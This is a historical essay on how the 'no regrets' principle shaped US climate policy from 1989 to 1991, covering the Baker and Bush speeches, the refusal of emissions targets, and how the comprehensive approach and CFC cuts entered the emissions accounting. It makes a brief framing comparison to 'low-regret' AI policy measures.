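# "No regrets" in early US climate policy, and whether low-regret AI measures could also become a limit on action

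## What is a no-regrets measure, and what was being decided in 1989?

In climate policy, a no-regrets measure is a step that cuts greenhouse gas emissions and would be worth taking even if the climate never changed. The idea became important around 1989, when governments were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on global warming and what to put in it. The George H. W. Bush administration made it a principle of US climate policy. Between 1989 and 1997, administration officials, and then industry groups and climate skeptics, used it to argue against binding limits on emissions. Advocates now use a similar term, "low-regret", for AI policies that would cost little if the harm people fear never came. This is a looser test than no-regrets because it allows a measure to have a small net cost.

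### A measure that pays for itself

The standard definition comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change (1995) defines no-regrets measures as those whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, at least equal their cost to society, without counting the benefits of slowing climate change. This exclusion makes the category useful because someone who thinks warming is a false alarm and someone who expects a catastrophe can agree on which measures qualify.

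Office lighting is one example of a no-regrets measure. In January 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, launched a voluntary program in which companies promised to upgrade the lighting in 90 percent of their floor space within five years, but only where the change was profitable and didn't make the lighting worse. The EPA's *Green Lights Program* (1992), a report on the first year, gives a typical return of 20 to 30 percent a year on the money invested. Some upgrades returned much more. In one worked case, a sensor that turns off the lights when a private office is empty saves 941 kilowatt-hours a year and repays its price in 1.1 years, so a company would want it for the savings on electricity alone. Because power stations burn less fuel, the sensor also prevents about 1,500 pounds of carbon dioxide emissions a year, along with some of the gases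 that cause acid rain and smog.

The EPA itself asked why companies needed a federal agency to talk them into efficient lighting if it was so profitable. The equipment had been on sale for five to ten years and typically held between 1 and 5 percent of the market. Managers treated lighting as overhead and gave it little thought. Tenants whose fixed rent included electricity gained nothing from using less, and landlords who passed the bill on to tenants had little reason to buy better fixtures. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its 2001 assessment, states more generally that no-regrets measures exist only where markets or institutions work badly and a policy can correct the fault for less than the correction is worth.

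For this reason economists and engineers have long disagreed about how many no-regrets measures there are. Economic models that assume the economy is already efficient rule them out, since every cut in emissions then has a cost, while engineering studies that estimate the cost of each technology separately find many. In 1995 the IPCC reported agreement that energy efficiency might improve by perhaps 10 to 30 percent beyond existing trends, over two to three decades, at no net cost.

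### Floor and ceiling

A government can treat its list of no-regrets measures as a floor, the least it will do, or as a ceiling, the most it will do. With a floor, it adopts the listed measures and either adds costlier ones later or judges the costlier ones on their own merits. It refuses anything costlier if it treats the list as a ceiling.

An official who calls for "no regrets" measures may mean them as a floor for climate policy or as a ceiling. Either way, the official can argue that these measures pay off whatever the climate does. Someone who wants a floor concludes that scientific doubt is no reason to delay them, while someone who wants a ceiling adds that going further would be a bet on doubtful science. Both are right that these measures pay off, but they disagree about other measures, which the definition of "no regrets" does not cover.

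In the climate policy of the time, nearly the same phrase could describe a minimum for action or a limit on it. In November 1989, ministers and officials from about 70 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. In the *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change*, they agreed that countries should, "as a first step", take actions "beneficial in their own right". These actions were a minimum, because the declaration also calls for industrialized countries to reduce emissions. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), a history of the climate treaty by the EPA officials Hecht and Tirpak, describes American policy in the negotiations as resting on programs "useful in their own right". Because that policy also rejected targets, the programs were a limit on action.

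*U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler, 2015) published declassified State Department memos from the first weeks of the Bush administration. In one, dated February 27, 1989, officials advised Secretary of State James Baker that scientific uncertainty made the cost of a major cutback in fossil fuels hard to justify politically. They recommended "prudent measures" that "we would never regret", such as more efficient energy use and replanting forests, much as Baker had in a speech that winter. Yet less than three weeks earlier, the same bureau had warned in another memo, "We simply cannot wait". The memos don't settle whether the later list was where the department meant to start or where it expected to have to stop. How officials respond to a proposed measure with a net cost is a better guide than the wording. The IPCC considered in 1995 whether to go beyond no-regrets measures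 and found grounds for doing so, including the risk of serious damage and the case for precaution.

### What scientists knew and what they disputed

In 1989, scientists agreed that carbon dioxide and several other gases trap heat, and that people were adding these gases to the atmosphere, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which Hecht and Tirpak cite, showed carbon dioxide rising from about 315 parts per million in 1957 to about 350 in 1988. A common estimate was that the Earth would probably warm by 1.5 to 4.5°C before the middle of the 21st century if the trend continued.

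That wide range reflected real gaps in knowledge. The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of 1990 lists clouds, oceans, polar ice sheets and the natural sources and sinks of greenhouse gases (a sink, such as a growing forest, absorbs them) as only partly understood. Predictions of the timing, size and regional pattern of warming were therefore uncertain. The panel's scientists also thought it unlikely that the human effect could be detected unequivocally in temperature records for a decade or more.

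Some people were more certain than that, in both directions. James Hansen, a climate modeler at NASA, told a Senate committee in 1988 that he was 99 percent certain that the buildup of greenhouse gases, not chance, had caused the warmth of the 1980s. The Marshall Institute, a Washington group whose report circulated widely in the White House, held that computer models were too inaccurate to justify any policy response. It expected answers within three to five years if the government spent more on modeling. Hecht and Tirpak record that academic and government scientists criticized the report for its lack of peer review and its optimistic timeline. The length of the wait matters to the argument for a ceiling, because taking only free measures for three years while scientists resolve the uncertainty is a fairly small gamble, but it becomes a larger one if the wait lasts well over a decade.

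### The Toronto target

The debate over emissions targets began in Toronto in June 1988, when more than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries met at Canada's invitation. The World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) called for a cut in carbon dioxide emissions of about 20 percent from 1988 levels by 2005, as "an initial global goal", with industrialized nations leading the way. Hecht and Tirpak give the deadline as 2000, but the conference statement has 2005. The earlier date may come from *Escaping the Heat Trap* (1988), a separate statement in which non-governmental organizations at the conference asked the major wealthy nations for a 20 percent cut by 2000.

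Participants expected about half of the cut to come from energy efficiency and conservation, where many no-regrets measures lie. The other half would come from changing the energy supply to lower-carbon fuels, renewables and perhaps nuclear power, and much of that would probably have cost something. The EPA estimated that one no-regrets measure, installing every profitable lighting upgrade in the United States, would have cut national carbon dioxide emissions by about 4 percent.

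Even a 20 percent cut in emissions was modest compared with the cut of more than 50 percent that the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere thought necessary to stop carbon dioxide from accumulating in the air. If yearly emissions only hold level, the gas keeps building up. Level emissions and level concentrations are easy to confuse because negotiators of the later treaty called both "stabilization." Hecht and Tirpak report that the treaty's ultimate objective is to stabilize the concentrations of greenhouse gases in the air at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. In the dispute over emissions targets, though, "stabilization" usually meant returning yearly emissions to their 1990 level by 2000.

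Diplomats used the phrase "targets and timetables" for commitments like Toronto's, which set a level of emissions and a date for reaching it. A government can accept one without the other. In November 1989 the White House (1989) announced that it agreed industrialized nations should stabilize carbon dioxide emissions "as soon as possible", which sets no date. Targets can also be binding or non-binding. A state that accepts a binding target violates international law if its emissions are too high, even when the cause is a growing economy or cheap oil. A non-binding target is a declared aim. The Toronto goal was weaker still, because the people who adopted it were not there to negotiate a treaty.

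In 1988, two UN agencies, the Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, set up the IPCC as an official body to advise governments. It had one working group on the science, one on the effects of warming and one on possible responses. The United States had proposed the panel and chaired the group on responses. According to Hecht and Tirpak, some American agencies saw an international assessment as a way to "buy time" before any serious decision, but others wanted it because a similar assessment had helped to build agreement on protecting the ozone layer. Any delay was short, because the panel's first scientific report, in 1990, set off the treaty negotiations.

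### Two models from the ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage it. Governments had dealt with this threat in two treaties, and people planning a climate treaty looked to both as models.

The Vienna Convention of 1985 placed a general duty on nations to take "appropriate actions" and arranged cooperation on research and monitoring, but it put no limits on CFCs. Lawyers call this a framework convention, an agreement that sets aims, institutions and reporting duties but leaves specific limits to later agreements called protocols. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set the limits. A negotiating draft from that spring, which Wampler describes as close to the final text, included a freeze on production or use at 1986 levels, a 20 percent cut two years later and a further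 30 percent cut in the mid-1990s. The protocol took effect on January 1, 1989, less than three weeks before Bush became president.

For ozone, Vienna and Montreal were two stages of one effort. At Vienna, the United States had introduced the resolution that started talks on a binding protocol, and the protocol followed two years later. They were competing models only for what a climate treaty should contain at the outset. A government that asked for a climate treaty on the Vienna pattern might want limits to follow soon or might hope they never would, so the ambiguity between floor and ceiling arose again in the treaty's design. The Toronto participants clearly wanted a convention that would serve as a framework for protocols, and they did not want countries to delay other action in the meantime. Fortier (1988) passed their statement to the United Nations in *Letter dated 21 September 1988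 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*, which also announced a meeting of legal and policy experts in Ottawa the next February to discuss such a convention.

The ozone precedent was limited because CFCs were a narrow group of products. Curbs on greenhouse gases would, as Wampler notes, affect sectors from energy to manufacturing and transport, so more agencies in Washington had a stake in the outcome.

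The State Department conducted the negotiations, and its usual ally was the EPA. In 1987 the two had defended the ozone protocol against the Interior Department, the trade representative's office and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending for the president. Ronald Reagan had to overrule members of his own cabinet to settle the dispute. State and the EPA had also supported the idea of a climate convention before Bush took office. The Energy Department generally argued that the science was too weak to base policy on.

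Hecht and Tirpak name three White House officials under Bush as the most important in shaping the American position during the treaty talks: John Sununu, the chief of staff; Richard Darman, the budget director; and Michael Boskin, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers. These officials doubted that the evidence for warming justified the cost of acting on it. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, reviewed federal climate policy at the end of Bush's first year. Its *Global Warming* (1990) reports that the president had designated no person or agency to lead and that the administration had no coordinated national policy.

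These officials had to choose between a framework alone and a framework with limits from the start. When formal negotiations opened in February 1991, the United States asked for a treaty like the Vienna Convention, and European governments wanted one like the Montreal Protocol, with targets and timetables for carbon dioxide. Under a framework alone, the United States would have to give other countries plans and reports, which it could fill with no-regrets measures. If the treaty included limits, it would have to meet an emissions target by a set year, even if those measures were not enough.

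## How did no-regrets become the administration's answer to emissions targets?

The administration first presented no-regrets as an argument against delay. On January 30, 1989, ten days after Bush took office, Secretary of State James Baker spoke at the first meeting of the IPCC's working group on responses to climate change. He told delegates from more than 40 countries that the world could "probably not afford to wait" until scientists had resolved every uncertainty, because "time will not make the problem go away". While research continued, he said, governments should start at once on steps "already justified on grounds other than climate change". The three steps he named, as quoted by Hecht and Tirpak, were cutting CFC emissions, using energy more efficiently and replanting forests.

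In this speech the three measures were a minimum. Baker was arguing with people who wanted to wait for better science, and he offered the measures as steps to take in the meantime. He promised nothing beyond them, and State Department papers that Wampler published show that he wanted any global solution to be "as specific and cost-effective as possible". But he didn't suggest refusing a measure because it had a net cost.

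Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who chaired the IPCC, responded the same day that efficiency was critically important but would not be enough. Fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world's energy, he told the Los Angeles Times (*40-Nation Environmental Panel*), and industrialized countries were on course to burn about 15 percent more by 2000. Limiting the warming would require substantial reductions, and governments would face hard decisions about replacing coal and oil. Bolin's figures were consistent with starting from Baker's list, but they were a strong reason to go further.

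The Los Angeles Times also reported that American agencies contradicted one another in a closed session of the same meeting. Rafe Pomerance of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, called the speech "a positive shift in commitment" compared with the Reagan years, but said it remained to be seen whether anyone in the administration would turn it into decisions.

### Baker withdraws

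Baker soon left the issue. Hecht and Tirpak write that he recused himself because of a potential conflict of interest, which they don't describe. Nathaniel Rich's history *Losing Earth* says that John Sununu, the chief of staff, went to Baker's office after the speech and told him to stay clear of "this greenhouse effect nonsense". The source notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book on climate denial, repeat this account. Both accounts could be true, but Hecht and Tirpak are a little unreliable about Baker. They date his speech to February, while the IPCC's *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III* (2018) gives January 30 as the first day of the meeting. They also call it his only speech on the subject, but he gave another a year later.

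Whatever the reason, the State Department lost its most senior advocate. A 1990 dispute over the ozone layer suggests how much that mattered. Sununu and the budget director, Richard Darman, opposed a fund to help poorer countries replace CFCs. Bush overruled them after William Reilly, the head of the EPA, and chemical company executives appealed to him, and Baker warned him that Sununu's resistance was complicating relations with European allies. According to a press report from the time, quoted in Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush, Part II* (2015), neither Baker nor industry pressed Bush this way on global warming.

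The administration's policy was still unsettled in the spring of 1989. In April, 24 senators from both parties asked Bush to cut emissions without waiting for the IPCC. In early May, the *New York Times* reported that the budget office had altered congressional testimony by the NASA scientist James Hansen. *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* (Waldman and Hulac, 2018) describes the changes as toning down his conclusions. Hecht and Tirpak point out that the budget office reviews all officials' testimony, but the story embarrassed the White House. On May 12, Bush announced that he expected "formal negotiations" on a framework convention. His statement does not mention emissions limits (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989).

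### Noordwijk

At the Noordwijk conference that November, the administration had to take a position on a date for stabilizing emissions, and two accounts of the outcome differ. Besides the agreement to stabilize emissions "as soon as possible", the White House announced that the United States thought it timely to "investigate quantitative targets". Hecht and Tirpak write that the United States, supported by Japan and the Soviet Union, blocked a declaration setting specific goals.

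Both accounts can be accurate. A government that has refused to commit to a target year can still accept "as soon as possible", and the White House reported the agreement without mentioning the refusal. Hecht and Tirpak's summary seems less consistent. They also write that representatives of 68 countries made commitments at Noordwijk to stabilize emissions by 2000, which makes sense only if these were the aims of individual governments and not something the conference adopted.

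The rest of the White House announcement described what the country was already doing. Reilly and Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser, had told the conference about the Clean Air Act, stricter fuel standards for cars, energy conservation, reforestation and a plan to raise climate research spending from $500 million to about $1 billion. Bush had also committed to ending CFC use by 2000. The White House said these measures meant the United States was "already playing a leading role" in reducing carbon dioxide. Baker had recommended much the same measures in January as a reason not to wait, but in November, after turning down a deadline, the administration presented them as proof of leadership.

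### The policy gets a name

On February 5, 1990, Bush became the first American president to address the IPCC. He described steps that "make sense on their own merits", including more efficient energy technology, a revised Clean Air Act and a program to plant a billion trees a year (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). He cited the manufacturer 3M as a model because it had saved more than half a billion dollars since 1975 by preventing pollution. He repeated an offer to host the first round of treaty talks and did not mention emissions targets.

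Bush introduced his list with the words "even as we wait for the benefits of this research". A year earlier, Baker had told the same organization that waiting was probably too risky for the world. Bush cited Baker's speech only for the point that global solutions should be specific and cost-effective.

Sununu reportedly ordered changes to the speech to mute the administration's concern about warming. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry* reports his explanation that he had merely made it "reflective" of policy. Environmentalists at the meeting had hoped for specific goals for cutting carbon dioxide. Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club called the speech "a gross disappointment" and said it had more about economics than the environment.

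Three weeks later, on February 26, Baker explained the policy to a meeting of state governors. "It's a policy that we call the no-regrets policy," he said, according to the transcript of the National Governors' Association's *1990 Winter Meeting, First Plenary Session* (1990). He meant more research and actions that were fully justified in their own right, such as an end to CFCs, tree planting and energy efficiency. If research showed that the climate would not change significantly, he argued, the country would "have no regrets" because it would have gained other benefits. If the findings were more troubling, it would already have taken prudent steps. He urged other nations to join in.

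This seems to be the earliest firmly dated use of the exact words by a senior American official. Baker probably didn't coin them, since "we call" implies that his colleagues were already using the phrase, and his department had come close a year before with its memo about measures "we would never regret". The words don't appear in the *Los Angeles Times* report from the day of his first speech, or in the passages that Hecht and Tirpak quote. Some later accounts still date the phrase to that speech, including *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on the climate history site All Our Yesterdays. The mistake is easy to make because Baker named the same three measures on both occasions.

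When Baker named the policy in his speech, he did not present it as a limit on action. He didn't reject costlier measures, and he closed by telling the governors that people had an "unquestioned responsibility to act" despite all the uncertainties. Governor Madeleine Kunin of Vermont, responding to his account of environmental diplomacy as a whole, agreed that it was "a beginning stage" and asked whether something on the scale of the Marshall Plan might follow. Baker agreed that environmental and economic policy had to be linked, but he did not commit to anything on that scale.

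### An older argument for acting early

Americans had argued for acting on uncertain environmental science long before 1989, and some had been willing to pay for it. Hecht and Tirpak trace the climate policy debate partly to the climatologist Stephen Schneider, whose 1976 book *The Genesis Strategy* recommended "maintaining large margins of safety" against threats to human survival. Like no-regrets, Schneider's strategy called for action before the science was settled. But a margin of safety, such as a grain reserve, costs money to maintain and may never pay for itself.

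Ronald Reagan's administration had reasoned in Schneider's way about the ozone layer. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later recalled that he and Reagan had backed the ozone treaty as an "insurance policy". People pay for insurance knowing that they may never make a claim. Wampler quotes Shultz's account of how they suggested to doubters that anyone must have at least a little doubt and might be wrong, so everyone should agree to insure.

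Baker told the governors that the no-regrets policy meant "hedging our bets", but it covered only actions that were worth taking anyway. Hedging normally means paying some cost now to protect against an uncertain harm. Under Shultz's reasoning, doubt about the science was a reason to pay that premium. A strict no-regrets policy rules it out, however serious the possible harm.

### Why the White House refused targets

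Sununu, Darman and Michael Boskin, the president's chief economist, had three main concerns about a climate treaty, according to Hecht and Tirpak.

One objection to binding targets was their cost. Government and academic economists disagreed widely about the cost of cutting emissions, and in 1990 Boskin's council published estimates that ran into the trillions of dollars. A country that accepts a binding target before it knows the cost has to pay whatever it turns out to be. The officials also worried that Congress would write a target into domestic law without enough information about its economic effects.

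They were also concerned that a climate treaty might bring demands for large payments to poorer countries. The dispute over the CFC fund had alarmed Sununu and Darman because they saw it as a precedent, and changing how developing countries would produce their energy was a much bigger job than replacing CFCs. When the United States finally agreed to contribute to the fund, it insisted on strong language that this set no precedent.

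According to Washington Monthly, Bush's top aides also all thought the evidence on the size, effects and causes of warming was shaky. They believed that the European proposals to burn less coal and oil would put American industry at a disadvantage. Waldman and Hulac report that Sununu, who had a degree in engineering, ran his own simple climate models and concluded that the scientists were wrong.

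Sununu seems to have had a further motive. William Stevens, a *New York Times* science reporter quoted in the notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, wrote that Sununu saw the drive to limit carbon dioxide as the latest cause of people opposed to economic growth. Just before Bush's address to the IPCC, Sununu complained that "faceless" environmental bureaucrats wanted to force Americans to give up their cars. Hecht and Tirpak add that all three officials mistrusted European governments' intentions. Better climate models will do little to change an official's mind about a target if he believes the other side wants to restrain growth for its own sake or to embarrass the United States.

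None of these concerns applied to no-regrets measures, so the three officials could accept them without giving up any of their objections to a treaty with limits.

### Dissent at the EPA and the State Department

Officials at the State Department wanted more. On February 15, 1989, the department's environment bureau advised in a memo, which Wampler published, that the United States would fail to persuade other nations to act unless it was "willing to reduce its own emissions". William Nitze, a deputy assistant secretary there, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the country needed a coherent energy policy and that the question was which measures would be "salable politically".

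EPA staff had proposed going further in a report on ways to stabilize and reduce emissions, which Congress requested in 1986 and wanted by March 1988. They called for more efficient cars, tougher appliance standards, faster adoption of renewable energy and carbon taxes. Other agencies fought over the draft, and the report did not come out until 1990. Supporters of a carbon tax usually have to count the benefits of slowing climate change to justify a high rate, so it matters whether no-regrets is treated as a minimum or as a limit.

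The dissenters did not resign or publicly break with the president. Reilly presented the official position at Noordwijk, and his staff worked on the measures the White House would allow. They designed efficiency programs such as Green Lights and produced the emissions data that Hecht and Tirpak believe eventually moved the United States to accept the 1992 treaty. Hecht and Tirpak worked at the EPA and may overrate its part. Still, their account suggests that people in the administration used the same list of measures for different purposes. EPA staff who had already proposed a carbon tax saw profitable lighting as a first step.

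### The official defense

*A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991) sets out in full the administration's position and its proposals for international environmental policy. C. Boyden Gray, the White House counsel, and the lawyer David Rivkin published it in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in July 1991, and its title extends the phrase from climate to the environment in general. Gray had already helped to design the American negotiating position. In 1990 he and Richard Stewart, an assistant attorney general, gave IPCC delegates a seminar on the comprehensive approach, under which a country would count all greenhouse gases, and the sinks that absorb them, in one total.

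Administration officials made a reasonable case for their policy in speeches and in the treaty talks. The United States was spending more on climate research than any other country, and Bush promised regular reassessments of the science, so waiting had a purpose. A government can also more confidently promise to carry out a program than to reach a level of emissions, which it only partly controls. American officials doubted that the Europeans could keep their own promises. Hecht and Tirpak conceded in 1995 that these doubts had proved partly correct, because the European Community had made a carbon tax central to its policy and still had not agreed on one.

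These are better arguments against binding dates than against measures with a net cost. A government that fears missing a target can refuse the target and still adopt a small carbon tax, which it controls and can repeal. To defend no-regrets, the administration needed a separate reason to reject measures with a net cost. Of the three concerns, only the belief that the science was too weak to justify paying anything provided one.

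### When the floor became a ceiling

The change first appeared at Noordwijk in November 1989, when the United States refused to agree to a target date and pointed to measures it was already taking. The White House had still agreed to investigate targets, so the change was not yet complete. By the time the treaty talks opened in February 1991, the United States was, in Hecht and Tirpak's words, "flatly opposed" to targets, and no-regrets was one of the principles of its policy. Other governments continued to treat no-regrets measures as a minimum. In 1990 the IPCC found reason to "begin adopting response strategies" that could be justified immediately despite the uncertainty, and several European countries combined such measures with targets of their own.

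The documents show less about intent. None of the declassified memos that Wampler published contains a plan to use no-regrets measures to block a target. The memos end in May 1989, six months before Noordwijk, and the State Department officials who wrote them were pressing for action. Sununu's editing of the 1990 speech is the clearest sign of deliberate control over the language, but he admitted only to making the text match existing policy.

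Historians and participants give different explanations for why the administration's position hardened. Wampler attributes it to growing opposition from business, while Hecht and Tirpak emphasize projected economic costs and describe no-regrets as a reflection of scientific uncertainty. Jerry Taylor, a former climate skeptic whom Waldman and Hulac interviewed, thinks that Republican policy "could have gone either way". On any of these accounts, the White House had reasons to refuse targets apart from no-regrets, but the phrase gave it something to propose instead. Baker's three measures were popular and already under way, so the president could tell other governments that the United States was acting while his advisers resisted a deadline.

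## What was in the 1991 programme, and how were its reductions counted?

On February 4, 1991, as treaty talks opened in Chantilly, Virginia, the White House released a brochure called *America's Climate Change Strategy*. *Global Climate Change* (Justus and Morrissey, 1993), a briefing for Congress, describes it as the outline of the no-regrets policy. The brochure listed measures and forecast that, with all of them combined, US greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 would be "equal to or below 1987 levels", according to a passage that Hecht and Tirpak quote. Michael DeLand, who chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, told delegates that the country would stabilize its emissions at that level, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Eases Position on Global Warming* (1991).

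The American figure was only a forecast of total greenhouse gas emissions, though it sounded like the targets that about a dozen industrialized countries had already announced. Most of those countries had promised to limit carbon dioxide. Under the American total, carbon dioxide emissions could rise as long as emissions of other greenhouse gases fell. The administration still opposed targets, and its own analysts did not agree until 1992 on how much the country would emit in 2000.

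### Measures already under way

The main measures were the CFC phase-out, changes to the Clean Air Act, efficiency programs such as Green Lights, and tree planting. Most had begun before the brochure appeared, for reasons other than climate. The United States had to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, which governments had tightened in June 1990, and under its own laws. Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, presented those laws as protection for the ozone layer and said that a new farm bill had launched part of the tree-planting program. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, mainly to reduce acid rain, smog and toxic pollution. The amendments took ten years of effort, according to *Changing by Degrees* (1991), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

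Green Lights was newer, started by the EPA only a month earlier under its existing powers. The administration also included parts of its national energy strategy, which were proposals for new policy. But Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Framework Convention on Climate Change*, said some of these were still waiting for Congress sixteen months later.

Peter Morrisette and Andrew Plantinga pointed out the overlap that spring in Resources for the Future's *Carbon dioxide emissions and global warming* (1991). They wrote that the United States had not yet explicitly pursued no-regrets climate policies and had instead "identified existing policies" that also happened to limit greenhouse gases. In March 1991, officials, business people and environmentalists discussed the climate treaty off the record at Harvard. One participant said the debate in Washington was about whether to devote "any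 new resources" to climate change, according to the Belfer Center's *Negotiating a Global Climate Change Agreement* (1991).

The administration had a reasonable answer to this criticism. Avoiding a ton of emissions has the same effect on the climate whatever the motive, and a government that gets no credit for earlier laws has a reason to delay new ones until a treaty rewards them. This defends the forecast as a statement about American emissions, but it doesn't show that the no-regrets policy had reduced them, because Congress would have passed most of these laws anyway.

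### How the comprehensive approach works

The forecast relied on the comprehensive approach, which the United States had proposed in 1990. A country using this method estimates how many tons of each greenhouse gas it emits in a year. It multiplies each amount by a weight, which is how much warming a ton of that gas causes relative to a ton of carbon dioxide. It then adds up the results and subtracts the carbon dioxide that its forests and other sinks absorb.

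The weights came from the Global Warming Potential, an index in the IPCC's 1990 scientific report. It combines how strongly a gas traps heat with how long the gas stays in the air. Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, wrote the American task force's own paper on the method, *A Comprehensive Approach to Addressing Potential Climate Change* (1991). In a later chapter, *Designing Global Climate Regulation*, he gives weights of roughly 20 for methane and 300 for nitrous oxide. With those weights, the calculation is:

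net total = carbon dioxide + (20 × methane) + (300 × nitrous oxide) + other weighted gases − carbon dioxide absorbed by sinks

Suppose a small country emits 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide, 10 tons of methane and 1 ton of nitrous oxide, and its new forests absorb 100 tons of carbon dioxide. If a ton of methane counts as 20 tons of carbon dioxide and a ton of nitrous oxide counts as 300, the country's net total is 1,000 + 200 + 300 − 100, or 1,400 tons of "carbon dioxide equivalent". To reach a promised total of 1,300, it can burn less coal, plant more trees, or repair pipelines that leak 5 tons of methane. A 100-ton reduction counts the same whichever way the country makes it, so it can choose the cheapest.

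### The case for counting every gas

Wiener cites an Energy Department estimate of the cost of cutting US emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. The cost would be 75 percent lower if the country could cut any greenhouse gas rather than only carbon dioxide from energy. Counting sinks as well would bring the saving to 90 percent.

Counting only carbon dioxide can also lead governments to choose the wrong measures. A power station that switches from coal to natural gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide for the same energy. But natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it leaks before it is burned. Wiener calculates that a leak of 6 percent could cancel the benefit, and says that Russian pipelines often lost more than that. On his own rounded figures, the break-even point appears to be nearer 12 percent. Burning a ton of methane instead of coal emits 2.75 tons of carbon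 dioxide and saves about the same amount, and almost 0.14 tons of methane would have to leak to cancel that saving. The exact threshold depends on the weight given to methane, but a government that ignores leaks could overestimate the benefit of switching fuels.

The weights are partly a matter of judgment. Methane stays in the air for only about ten years, so its weight falls when warming is counted over a longer period. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed about 55 percent of the warming from recent emissions to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus (1991), in *The Economics of the Greenhouse Effect*, put carbon dioxide's share at about 80 percent when he weighted the gases by their total long-term warming. Some critics wanted to begin with carbon dioxide, which is easier to measure, and add other gases later. Wiener replied that countries and industries that gained from rules covering only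 carbon dioxide would resist adding the others, and that even imperfect weights were better than treating the other gases as harmless.

I find Wiener's case for counting all gases convincing as an argument about how to meet a limit.

The savings Wiener describes, though, are on the cost of reaching a target. The White House promoted an efficient way to meet a target but refused to accept one. Wiener himself notes in *Policy Design for International Greenhouse Gas Control* that a formal system for trading emission allowances cannot function without caps.

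### What CFCs did to the total

CFCs made the choice of method especially important. In November 1989 the White House said they accounted for about 25 percent of US greenhouse emissions, and the country had already committed to ending their use by 2000.

To illustrate with that percentage, rather than the brochure's own calculations, suppose total emissions are 100 units, of which 25 are CFCs. If CFC emissions fall to zero, all other emissions can grow by one third, from 75 units to 100, without raising the total. The country could still say truthfully that it had stabilized its greenhouse gas emissions.

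The illustration left room for carbon dioxide emissions to rise by one third, which was more than the country was likely to need by 2000. The Office of Technology Assessment expected these emissions to rise by about 50 percent between 1987 and 2015 without new policies, which works out to about 20 percent by 2000 at a steady rate. The real margin was smaller than in the illustration, because old air conditioners and insulation keep releasing CFCs after production stops, and some of the replacement chemicals are also greenhouse gases. Still, the phase-out could have offset much or all of the growth in carbon dioxide. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, so using that year as the baseline gave the United States credit for nearly all the CFC cuts that followed.

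European governments objected to this use of CFCs. Every party to the Montreal Protocol had already promised to cut them, so counting the same cuts toward a climate treaty would reward governments for keeping that promise. Critics at the Chantilly talks told the Los Angeles Times that the emphasis on other gases was an attempt to divert attention from carbon dioxide. The objection to CFCs does not apply to methane or nitrous oxide, which no such agreement covered. Canada, for example, endorsed the comprehensive approach and also promised to hold its emissions of all greenhouse gases except CFCs at their 1990 level. In 1991 Britain proposed that the European Community accept the American method, excluding CFCs, if the United States accepted phased targets, but the United States refused.

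In October 1991 a report from the UN Environment Programme cast doubt on the weight given to CFCs, concluding that they might warm the planet much less than researchers had assumed. CFCs trap heat directly, but they also destroy ozone, which is a greenhouse gas. The report found more ozone loss in the lower stratosphere than earlier estimates, and the resulting cooling seemed to be about as large as the direct warming. Justus and Morrissey caution that the finding was preliminary and that the cooling would be uneven, strongest at high northern latitudes and at certain times of year. They add that, if confirmed, the finding could invalidate the argument that cutting CFCs would make up for rising carbon dioxide.

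In the illustration, giving CFCs a weight of zero reduces the starting total to 75 units. If other emissions then grow to 100 units, the total rises by a third. Under the old weights, the same changes in emissions from factories, cars and power stations would have left the total stable.

The United States eventually dropped CFCs from its proposal. Hecht and Tirpak don't give a date or a reason, so it is unclear whether the new science, European pressure or both persuaded the administration. The change removed the strongest objection to the comprehensive approach, but the country could no longer use CFC cuts under the ozone treaty to offset its carbon dioxide emissions.

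### How much could the country cut cheaply?

Without CFCs, the country would need other cuts, and experts disagreed about their cost. The National Academy of Sciences' *Climate Change Policy* (1993) summarizes the work of a panel that met before the 1992 treaty. The Congressional Budget Office's *Carbon Charges as a Response to Global Warming* (1990) examines a tax on fossil fuels. The president's Council of Economic Advisers (1990) published a much longer-term estimate, which Hecht and Tirpak quote. These studies and the technology office's measured different things:

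| Source | What it measured | Emissions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences | Cheap ways to cut or offset all greenhouse gases | 10–40% below 1990 | Very low |
| Office of Technology Assessment, "Moderate" package | Carbon dioxide measures that mostly pay for themselves | 15% above 1987 by 2015 | Net saving |
| Office of Technology Assessment, "Tough" package | Carbon dioxide measures that are feasible but often difficult or expensive | 20–35% below 1987 by 2015 | Between a $20 billion saving and a $150 billion cost per year |
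| Congressional Budget Office | A carbon tax rising to $100 per ton of carbon in 2000 | Carbon dioxide between 5% above and 6% below 1988 in 2000 | 1–2% of national output per year in the first decade |
| Council of Economic Advisers | A switch to less polluting energy | Carbon dioxide 20% lower by 2100 | $800 billion to $3.6 trillion in total by 2100 |

The Academy's range, which looks the most encouraging, covers all greenhouse gases, and one of the panel's main options was ending emissions of CFCs and related chemicals. The range therefore can't show how far carbon dioxide emissions alone could fall at low cost.

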